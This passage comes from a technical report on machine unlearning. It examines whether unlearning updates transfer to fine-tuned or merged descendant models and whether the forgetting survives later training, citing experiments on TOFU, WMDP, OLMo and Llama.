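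Yoshida and colleagues combine the squared sizes of the two cross-effects into one score. Across pairs of eight image tasks, a higher score went with lower accuracy retained after adding both vectors, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.84 in two smaller CLIP models and −0.61 in the largest. The experiments used tangent-space models and ordinary fine-tuning vectors, so they support the mechanism but don't measure it for an unlearning update. The clinic could compute half of such a score from its own letters, but it would need the forget prompts for the other half.

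Tangent-space models cost about twice as much to run, so later work looks for cheaper ways to train vectors that interfere less:

- Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, train just the attention layers, which they found behave more linearly than the whole network.
- Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, train only the weights to which the outputs are least sensitive. They found that these can be identified with data from one task and are much the same for others.
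- Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, train an ordinary model to imitate a tangent-space model's activations. Their method, DELTA, also penalises changes in sensitive directions, which it estimates from a general dataset. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

Sommariva and colleagues compared these methods at making a small CLIP model forget one image task at a time by subtraction. The figures are averages over eight tasks:

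| Training method for the subtracted vector | Accuracy on the task to forget (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4 | 60.5 |
| Least sensitive weights only | 18.4 | 61.1 |
| Attention layers only | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| DELTA | 9.6 | 62.1 |
| Tangent space | 9.3 | 60.5 |
| Tangent space with a penalty on cross-effects | 3.0 | 60.6 |

The method used to train a vector clearly affects how cleanly it can be subtracted. But the researchers subtracted each vector from the same base it came from, so the table does not show how well forgetting transfers. The methods would also come too late for much of the clinic's problem, because the clinic trained its model with ordinary fine-tuning in March, and in June the provider can control only Δ. Sommariva and colleagues intend DELTA for an organisation that controls both the fine-tuning and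 the merging.

Disentanglement may fail because two tasks rely on the same internal features. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that separate features are sufficient for disentanglement in the linear approximation, and show that the guarantee no longer holds when tasks share features. They add a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles. In a large CLIP model with only its attention layers trained, the penalty lowered accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten from 24.9% to 14.7%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by one point. Adding it to tangent-space training made little or no difference in two of the three models. A biography and a patient letter both contain names, dates and places, so a language model probably processes them with many of the same features.

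### What the task-negation theorem assumes

The similarity of the two tasks also determines the outcome in Li and colleagues' theorem on subtracting fine-tuning vectors. The theorem covers a one-layer, single-head transformer and binary classification tasks. Each input is a sequence of tokens. Some tokens carry the task's pattern μ or its opposite −μ, and the more common of the two determines the label. The other tokens are irrelevant. The network must be wide enough, and fine-tuning must run long enough with large enough batches, to learn each task almost perfectly.

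Let ρ = μ_Aᵀμ_B be the similarity between the patterns of tasks A and B, which ranges from −1 to 1. The edited model is the base plus A's vector plus λ times B's vector. Unlearning succeeds if the model keeps a small error on A and has a large one on B. Li and colleagues prove that this happens in three situations:

- For irrelevant tasks (ρ = 0), λ can be zero or any negative number, but the bound on A's error grows with the size of λ.
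- For contradictory tasks (ρ < 0), λ must be negative and stay within limits that depend on ρ.
- For aligned tasks (ρ > 0), there is a guarantee only if ρ is sufficiently below 1, and then λ must be zero or a small *positive* number.

In the aligned case, the theorem does not support subtracting anything. As with irrelevant tasks, it guarantees nothing about a descendant that inherited the unwanted material from its base.

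Contradictory tasks separated most cleanly in the experiment with coloured digits. When each colour indicated opposite labels in the two tasks, subtracting all of B's vector left accuracy at 94.2% on A and 5.0% on B. But with only two labels, a model that is wrong 95% of the time still reveals the answers, because anyone can reverse its predictions. A model retrained without B might score nearer to chance, so maximizing the loss is the wrong goal for privacy.

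### Descendants trained on the forget set or something close to it

The clinic's letters were unrelated to the article, but another holder might have fine-tuned the base model on a collection of biographies that includes the same person, or built a virology tutor from a model whose provider later unlearned dangerous biology.

If fine-tuning included the forget set, τ lowers the forget loss, which Δ is meant to raise. For example, suppose the forget loss has curvature 4 in a single weight, and the base is 0.5 away from the minimum because it learned the material imperfectly. An update of 1, directed away from the minimum, raises the base's forget loss by 4. If fine-tuning has moved the descendant to the minimum, the same update raises its loss by only 2. The descendant may also have stored the material in weights that Δ does not change.

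Li and colleagues tested such a case on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned one copy on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, and another on the first Harry Potter book alone. They then subtracted the second copy's weight change from the first. The table shows how far the model's text moved from each book, measured by Rouge-L, which is based on the longest word sequence two texts share. Similarity is the correlation between the outputs of models trained on each book.

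| Book | Similarity to the forgotten book | Fall in Rouge-L, full vector (%) | Fall in Rouge-L, low-rank vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter 1 (to forget) | – | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| Harry Potter 2 | 0.498 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.239 | 15.1 | 13.8 |

Subtracting the full vector lowered the score for the sequel almost as much as the score for the first book, which was the one to be removed. The low-rank vector lowered the first book's score nearly as much and the sequel's somewhat less, which is encouraging for updates in the form of adapters. As in the TOFU experiment by Cai and colleagues, the vector came from the base model, and subtracting it from a separately trained descendant also damaged related knowledge that the descendant was supposed to keep. This experiment has no retrained reference, though, so it is unclear how far the score for the first book should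 have fallen.

A holder who has the forget set and knows it was in the training data can do better than adding Δ alone. They could first use the method in *Unmerge* to remove the part of τ that came from the forget examples, then add Δ to remove what the base had learned. Nobody appears to have tested the two steps together. For the virology tutor, no choice of scale resolves the difficulty, because its users want some of the knowledge that the provider meant to remove.

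### Merged descendants

Merging can leave a model with only part of the update. For example, averaging a descendant of the July file with a descendant of the original leaves ½Δ. A holder who does not know this and adds the full update ends up with 1.5Δ. The holder should instead add ½Δ, or more generally (1 − s)Δ, where s is the combined weight of the unlearned parents in the average.

Errors in the update's scale matter disproportionately because, near a minimum of the loss, an update's effect grows with the square of its scale. In the example above, where Δ raised the base's forget loss by 2, ½Δ raises it by 0.5 and 1.5Δ by 4.5. Damage to retained knowledge follows the same rule, so 1.5Δ would do 2.25 times as much harm as Δ.

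In merges by task arithmetic, s also depends on which base the person subtracted. Measured from the January base, the unlearned parent's difference is Δ + τ₁, where τ₁ comes from its own fine-tuning, so giving it a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.4Δ. Measured from the July base, the difference is only τ₁, and the merged model has all of Δ or none of it, depending on which base the person adds the differences to. If the records are missing, a holder could estimate s from the published update:

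s ≈ Δᵀ(θ(merged) − θ0) / ΔᵀΔ

This is accurate only if the fine-tuning vectors have little overlap with Δ, and it assumes that the merge scaled every weight equally.

A merged model's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) gradually blended pairs of models and found that the blends kept knowledge both parents shared, while shortcuts that only one parent had learned were largely gone at the midpoint. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) likewise found that merging quickly degrades unshared knowledge. For the half-corrected merge, these findings could support opposite predictions. The memory of the article might fade because only one parent still has it, or the forgetting might fade because only one parent has the update. The merged model would have to be tested to find out which happens.

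Merging gives better results when every parent has forgotten something. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged a model that had forgotten ships with one that had forgotten aeroplanes, and the merged model had forgotten both. Adding a third model that had forgotten cats also worked, but the merged model became worse at recognising most other classes.

### Sign conflicts and TIES merging

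Parents often change the same weight in opposite directions, and an average then cancels part of each change. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such sign conflicts even when merging two models, and more of them as the number of models grew from 2 to 11. Their method deals with the conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim each parent's weight changes, keeping only the largest (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero.
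2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive and negative changes, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros and changes with the other sign.

Suppose the unlearned parent changed a weight by −0.02, entirely because of Δ, while two other parents changed it by +0.05 and +0.03. A plain average gives +0.02 and includes a third of the unlearning change. TIES chooses the positive sign and averages 0.05 and 0.03 to get +0.04, which leaves out the unlearning change. Trimming, the first step of TIES, might already have removed the −0.02 because it was too small. If trimming had instead removed only the other two parents' changes to that weight, the result would be −0.02, the full unlearning change.

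A TIES merge can therefore contain all of Δ at some weights and none of it at others. No single multiple of Δ corrects such a model, and the estimate of s above gives only an average. An update made of many small changes is most at risk of being lost, especially if the same parent's fine-tuning made larger changes. It is safest to merge versions of the parents that lack the update and then add Δ once to the result.

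Some newer merging tools could discard the update for a related reason. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference at each weight by the variance of the parents' changes, which can be positive even when only one parent has changed the weight, as with an unlearning update applied to a single parent. Computing this measure for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes of processor time, so a holder could at least see where the parents' changes differ before merging them.

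TIES can also help when the parents share a goal. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained two adapters to make a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn the same documents. One forgot too much and the other too little, and in the team's own tests they scored 0.481 and 0.504 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability. A linear merge of the two scored 0.244, while a TIES merge scored 0.806. Keeping 80% of the changes worked better than keeping 60% or all of them.

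The merged model still had serious faults. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it repeated the digit 6, and its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Its combined score on the competition's hidden data was 0.487. Both parents had also unlearned the same material, so their changes probably agreed in sign more often than they would have if only one parent had unlearned it.

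## How much does the forgetting weaken as the descendant moves away from its base?

How much Δ weakens as a descendant moves away from its base depends partly on how one measures distance. The clinic's model has moved some distance, and a model trained for months on medical literature has probably moved much further, so one would expect Δ to be weaker on the second model. In the earlier two-weight example, however, Δ worked perfectly on one descendant but failed or overshot on its neighbours, which were only a sixth as far from the base.

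### Measures of divergence

The simplest measure of how far the descendant has moved is the norm of its fine-tuning vector, ‖τ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. Anyone with both models' weights can compute it without any data. However, it counts changes to all weights equally, although some weights affect the outputs far more than others.

A curvature-weighted norm allows for this. The formula that McKinney and colleagues use to limit K-FADE's side effects also works for τ:

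KL divergence between base and descendant ≈ ½τᵀGτ

If G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the moves (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal size under G, though the second is ten times as long. The result also depends on the text used to compute G. For a transferred update, the forget set is the most informative choice because it shows whether fine-tuning disturbed the outputs that Δ is meant to change. For any public descendant, a provider can skip the approximation by running the descendant and the base on the forget set and comparing their predictions.

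Evidence suggests that curvature matters as well as distance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a pre-training method that makes a model's loss rise less steeply when its weights change. In a comparison using StarCoder, a collection of program code, the method reduced forgetting of earlier knowledge by 80% at the same fine-tuning loss. Two descendants equally far from the base may therefore differ greatly in how much of its behaviour they keep.

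A holder often knows only the number of further training steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. These are a rough guide at best, as the experiments below show.

### Linear mode connectivity

Another measure is the loss barrier between two models. Each point on the straight line between their weights is a blend of the two. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two models' own losses. Two models with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

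For example, the loss (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² for a model with two weights is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1, so the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. Halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.25. A path around the circle would avoid this barrier, but the straight line crosses it.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) defines a barrier as either a rise in loss on the retain set or a fall in loss on the forget set. Raising α from 0 to 1 also moves the descendant along a straight line, where it can meet the second kind of barrier. In the earlier example, the descendant at (−0.5, 0) met this barrier because its loss on the forget set was lowest after half the update.

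Barriers seem to be low between models unlearned from the same original. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran unlearning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with different random seeds and learning rates, using the 10% TOFU task. The resulting models lay in a shared region of good scores, and the best balance of forgetting and retention was often between them. Finding the best blend required tests of forgetting, because the training loss did not show where it was. Unlike the clinic's model, these models had not diverged through fine-tuning for other jobs.

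A low barrier between the descendant and the unlearned base does not guarantee a successful transfer, because the corrected model does not lie on the line between them. The corrected model, θ0 + τ + Δ, is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the base, the descendant and the unlearned base. Suppose the loss on ordinary text is w₁²w₂², with the base at (0, 0), the descendant at (1, 0) and the unlearned base at (0, 1). All three have zero loss, and the barrier between the last two is only about 0.06, but the corrected model, at (1, 1), has a loss of 1.

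### Moving a skill between OLMo checkpoints

The best controlled evidence on distance comes from experiments that transfer an added skill. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* uses five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from general training on web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a second stage of training on better and more technical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps.

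The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on maths problems from the same collection of 220,000 examples. They subtracted the original weights to get five updates, then added each update to the other four checkpoints. The checkpoint that supplies the update corresponds to the base in this report's terms, and the one that receives it corresponds to the descendant. These are the scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, in per cent:

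| Receiving checkpoint | No update | Update from 1 | Update from 2 | Update from 3 | Update from 4 | Update from 5 | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

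Checkpoint 5 does slightly better with the update from a neighbouring checkpoint than with its own fine-tuning. The update from checkpoint 3 still helps, but the one from checkpoint 1 comes from too far away and cuts the score from 65.5 to 19.6.

The number of training steps doesn't explain this pattern. Checkpoints 1 and 3 are 629,000 steps apart, yet the update from 1 raises the score of 3. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are only 6,000 steps apart, but the training data changed between them, and the update from 4 slightly lowers the score of 3. The update from 3 helps 4, and distance alone can't explain that difference because it is the same in both directions. The researchers suggest that stronger models make better use of a transferred skill. This effect matters less for forgetting, since a descendant has usually inherited the knowledge that Δ is meant to remove.

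They also conclude that transfer works best within a linearly connected region. However, they infer this from the pattern of scores, and differences in the checkpoints' mathematical ability could also have contributed to that pattern. The pattern was similar on MATH500, a harder test, except that the updates from checkpoints 1 and 2 improved checkpoint 4's score. Those updates had more than halved its score on GSM8K, so a single test can be misleading about whether an update still suits a model.

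### Why forgetting may transfer less well

Partial transfer is more useful for a skill than for forgetting. The update from checkpoint 3 gave checkpoint 5 about half the improvement that direct fine-tuning did, which is still useful in a maths model. But a descendant that received only half of K-FADE's effect on Zephyr would score about 47% on dangerous biology, far above chance.

Forgetting is also often a narrower change than learning to follow instructions. Many slightly different weight changes might make a model better at following instructions, because it already has most of the abilities it needs. Removing one person's article means disrupting a few particular associations, and Δ could miss them if fine-tuning has altered the features they depend on. Knowledge may be easier to destroy than to create, and Checkpoint 5's collapse shows how easily a misplaced update destroys an ability,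 but the damage may not fall on the intended target. In the CLIP experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, a random change of the same size as the real update removed very little of the targeted knowledge.

Some image generators provide a direct test. They produce an image in one to four steps instead of dozens because their developers trained them to imitate a slower teacher. Unlike the distilled students described earlier, they often start from the teacher's weights, so an update for the teacher can also fit them. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tried to remove unsafe content, mainly nudity, from such models. Erasure updates transferred from the teacher were significantly less effective in these models than in the teacher itself.

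Existing methods also worked poorly when applied directly to the fast models, so the transfer was not the only cause. Ziv and Sharif found that small changes to the weights or inputs could drastically alter what these models did next. Their method, designed for the fast models, reduced unsafe images to 4.6% in one of them, compared with at least 16.1% for earlier methods. Most of the content could therefore be removed, but only with an update computed for the fast model.

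In the same study, the weight changes from speeding up the models were mostly at right angles to those from erasure. Such changes can still interfere because the curvature H links different weights, so the interaction term, τᵀHΔ, can be large even when τᵀΔ is zero. Something similar happens in language models. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, the vectors for GSM8K and WMDP are nearly at right angles, yet fine-tuning an unlearned Zephyr model on GSM8K gradually brought back its knowledge of dangerous biology. RMU produced stronger forgetting at first than NPO, a method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, but RMU's forgetting faded faster.

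Other measurements show that the rate of fading varies widely. In *DurableUn* (2026), 50 steps of training on 200 general instructions raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 43.6% in a model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 3.7% to 11.3% in one unlearned with SCRUB. For the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), accuracy on forgotten topics was 5% after 200 steps of deliberate retraining and 15% after 1,000.

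These language models all received Δ before their further training, so that training could reverse it. The clinic's fine-tuning ended before Δ existed, so the forgetting may not fade at the same rates in its model. A more suitable experiment would fine-tune the original base, save a copy every few hundred steps, add the same Δ to each copy and measure the forgetting. No such measurements appear to have been published.

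Knowledge edits, small weight changes that replace one fact with another, offer another comparison. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data. The model generally retained the edited facts less well than facts learned in pre-training, which it recalled about 80% of the time both before and after fine-tuning. If unlearning updates behave like edits, this is bad for the provider, because Δ is a late, narrow change and the article belongs to the more durable pre-training knowledge.

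### From a light LoRA to a new base version

The expected result depends on how the descendant diverged, and most of these expectations come from related experiments:

| How the descendant diverged | Expected effect of adding Δ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light LoRA tuning | Much of the forgetting transfers, but not reliably | Inferred from knowledge edits |
| Full instruction tuning | Anything from almost full to very weak forgetting | Inferred from knowledge edits; one measurement after 200 steps of full fine-tuning, possibly with Δ added twice |
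| Continued pre-training | Hard to predict from the number of steps | Inferred from skill updates |
| New base version | Possibly strong if the versions are close; no targeted forgetting if training restarted from random weights | Inferred from skill updates |

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into three language models and then trained the models on commonsense questions, using either full fine-tuning or one of two kinds of low-rank adapter. On average, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the edits by 38%, and both kinds of adapter reduced it by just under 30%. The difference came from Llama 2, where full fine-tuning lowered the rate by 74% and adapters lowered it by 20–26%. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered it by only 4.5%, while adapters lowered it by 19–24%. Training few weights therefore doesn't guarantee that an adapter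 will leave an edit intact.

The editing method mattered just as much. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edits survived full fine-tuning undamaged, while AlphaEdit edits lost 65–81% of their success. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that barely affect existing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without raising its own loss. K-FADE might have the same weakness, because it also favours directions with little effect on retained text. However, its forgetting survived training on Wikitext better than that of RMU or ELM, which is some evidence against this.

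Checking whether τ and Δ changed the same layers may not help. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted longer when fine-tuning left the edited layer unchanged, but Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all layers.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then continued pre-training the base on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage they attached the old adapter and tested the model on MMLU. It always scored lower than the original base with the adapter, but higher than the new base alone. As with OLMo, more training did not always worsen the fit. The adapter worked best after the last of the four stages, possibly because news resembles Llama's original training data.

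The scale of each weight change also mattered. In a separate test with different further training, adding the base's change and the adapter at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy on a news-classification task. Scaling the base's change by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9 raised accuracy to 77.2%. Xu and colleagues could find these values because they had data for the task. A clinic without the forget set can't tune α this way, and reducing τ might weaken its model's letter-writing.

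Results for new base versions are more encouraging. For the transfer from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 mentioned earlier, *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* reports these scores, all for 8-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Base with 3.0 update | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
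| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The new model scores close to Llama 3.0 Instruct on most tests, so the update seems to have transferred almost in full. Where the model falls well short of Llama 3.1 Instruct, the main reason is probably that the older update came from weaker training.

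Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, found a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance. They also found that the instruction-tuning updates for the two Llama versions point in similar directions, which they attribute to shared training data. A provider could make the same comparison for forgetting by running one unlearning method on both versions and measuring the angle between the two updates.

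If the new version was trained from different random weights, weights in the same position no longer have the same role in both models. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the weights before transferring a skill to a new release. A provider that still has the forget set can instead run unlearning on the new base. This may not be possible for a privacy request if the provider has deleted its copy of the article.

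## Does the forgetting last if the descendant is trained again?

Suppose the clinic adds Δ to its letter-writing model in July and trains the corrected model on new letters in September. The weights become

θ0 + τ + Δ + τ₂

where τ₂ is the change from the new training. If the provider had instead asked the clinic to redo its fine-tuning on the July file, the weights would be θ0 + Δ + τ′. In both cases the model trains with Δ already in its weights, and this training can bring the forgotten article back even if no letter mentions it. Researchers call this relearning. Their experiments fine-tune an unlearned model, as the clinic would if it redid its fine-tuning. They are evidence about a corrected descendant only by analogy, because none of those models received Δ after fine-tuning for another job.

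### Recovery without the forgotten data

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In the main experiment, they made a network forget 500 unusual photos of aeroplanes from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They chose unusual photos because a model can recognise the aeroplane in a typical photo without having trained on it.

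A model retrained without the 500 photos classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level, so they had succeeded by this measure. The researchers then trained the unlearned models further on only the retained photos. Accuracy on the forgotten photos rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. If the retained photos alone could teach a model to recognise the forgotten ones, the retrained model would have improved too. The unlearned models must therefore have kept traces of the forgotten photos in their weights.

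The recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used photos the model had never seen. This is mildly encouraging for the clinic, whose letters were not in the provider's training data.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that helped predict which methods would resist relearning. Resistant methods had usually moved the weights further from the original (a larger ‖Δ‖). A loss barrier also often separated the resistant model from the original, whereas more fragile models remained linearly connected to it. Distance was the more reliable predictor. A method that trained directly for a barrier produced one, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than methods that increased the distance.

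They proposed two such methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on retained data. Weight Dist Reg rewards moving the weights away from their original values during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test photos. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar link in language models. Its method changes the weights more than two alternatives do and resists relearning better.

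### Fine-tuning a language model on unrelated tasks

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* tests a situation closer to the clinic's. One of its tests was the GSM8K training that restored knowledge of dangerous biology in unlearned Zephyr models. Another used AGNews, which teaches a model to sort news articles into four categories. The researchers also tested invariance regularisation, an addition to RMU and NPO.

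The addition uses a second dataset that has nothing to do with the forget set, in this case GSM8K. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number w and measures how quickly the loss on the maths problems changes as w moves away from 1. The provider then minimises

unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the maths loss at w = 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means that rescaling the outputs slightly would not improve the model's maths. The aim is to find an unlearned model that later training on other tasks has less reason to disturb.

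The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The last two columns show the average of three measurements, taken a quarter of the way through the fine-tuning, halfway through and at the end.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | GSM8K fine-tuning (%) | AGNews fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| RMU | 32 | 59 | 58 |
| RMU with invariance | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 52 |
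| NPO with invariance | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Fine-tuning on either GSM8K or AGNews undid most of RMU's effect, while invariance regularisation preserved nearly all of it. The AGNews result matters more because the provider had not used that dataset during unlearning. The model could still learn the new tasks, reaching 42.0% on GSM8K (41.3% for the original) and 91.8% on AGNews (93.2% for the original). Using three datasets in the penalty instead of one brought no further benefit.

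The protection was weaker when the later training included some of the forget set. One short round of this training raised the biology accuracy of the RMU model with invariance from 32% to 46%. It raised accuracy only from 34% to 40% for a variant of RMU that uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to keep its forgetting under small changes to the weights.

### Shared sentence patterns

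Unrelated datasets can differ greatly in how much forgotten content they bring back. Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had linked recovery to training data that shared a topic with the forgotten content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with that comparison. Larger datasets had received more training steps, and BLUR measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery sometimes peaked earlier. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery each reached, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the books.

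They then used TOFU to test whether training on the same topic or on similar wording brings back more forgotten information. After a model had forgotten the names of some invented authors, they trained it either on other facts about those authors or on similarly worded questions about different authors. The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the names.

Answers in the forget set repeated the same phrases around each name, and unlearning suppressed these phrases more strongly than the names themselves. The names returned because later training on similar sentences restored the phrases. This could affect the clinic even though its patients have no connection with the article, because biographies and patient letters may introduce people in similar phrases.

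A provider can reduce the problem before computing Δ by unlearning many different paraphrases of the forget questions. Yoon and colleagues generated the paraphrases with a language model, and with enough unlearning steps, the names no longer returned in their test. The model also forgot sooner and lost less of its other knowledge. Its average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning the original wording.

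### Newer methods that resist relearning

Several methods from 2026 reduce relearning further. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested fourteen unlearning methods and found substantial recovery in all of them. Many of these methods push less hard to forget a word once it becomes improbable, even if it is still a stronger candidate than it would be in the retrained reference. Their fix keeps pushing until the word falls to the reference's level. It lowered the average overlap between recovered and original answers from 0.41 to 0.18, but also removed some knowledge the model was meant to retain. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge forgotten with its method, JensUn++, did not return after training on harmless data.

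Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at how unlearning changes a model's internal activations. Activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many examples share. Standard unlearning mainly changes those directions, and later training easily changes them back. In a linear approximation, the fraction of a change that later training reverses is roughly

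1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cT = 3, training reverses 95% of a change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01. Their method therefore removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss.

When the method was combined with an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients, the forgetting lasted even when later training used most of the forget set. Accuracy on held-out biology questions rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is close to guessing, while with the underlying unlearning method alone it rose from 29.9% to 58.8%. The earlier technique accounts for most of this improvement, since it had already reduced accuracy after relearning to 29.7%. The combination had little effect on general knowledge, with an MMLU score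 of 64.5% compared with 65.1% for the original model.

A model could also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. That would be no use to a clinic that has to redo its fine-tuning. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, measured both properties and improved them together. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), starts from an already unlearned model and repeats these steps:

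1. Simulate relearning on a copy of the model, and record the resulting change in weights, r.
2. Add r both to the model and to a frozen copy from before this extra training, which serves as a reference.
3. Train an adapter on the model so that, with r added, it still fails on the forget set but matches the reference on the retain set.

The reference needs r as well, because otherwise the training in step 3 would penalise every change r makes, including useful learning. Finally, UMU compares saved versions of the model by how well each learns a new task. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the 1% TOFU task. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The first three columns of figures measure overlap with the forgotten answers, so lower is better. The two columns measured after further training show the worst result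 across several training settings.

| Method | Before further training | After training on part of the forget set | After training on general instructions | AGNews accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0 |
| With UMU, but r not added to the reference | 18.6 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 78.9 |
| With full UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 79.7 |
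| RMU with full UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 15.4 | 84.0 |

Without r in the reference, the model resisted relearning about equally well but learned the news task worse than an unprotected model did. Full UMU improved both. Across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two model families, it reduced recovery by an average of 28.8 points after training on a tenth of the forget set and 9.9 points after training on general instructions. It also raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. But RMU still scored 52.3, which is a serious failure, so the protection depends heavily on the original unlearning method.

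### Can an update both transfer and last?

The clinic needs an update that works on a model it was not computed for and survives further training, but these requirements may conflict. A larger Δ increases both the interaction term and the update's side effects, so it is more likely to degrade the clinic's letters. A smaller one is safer to add, but in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments the smallest updates were generally the easiest to reverse. To protect retained behaviour, *Unmerge* penalises the size of the change it subtracts, while Weight Dist Reg rewards larger changes. Weight Distortion looks especially hard to transfer because its Δ combines random noise with a repair fitted to the base, and the repair may not suit a descendant.

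The conflict may be less severe than the image experiments suggest. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found that in language models, which weights an update changes matters more than the distance. They scored each update by how much it concentrated on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, this score correlated at −0.78 with the amount of relearning, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they excluded models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

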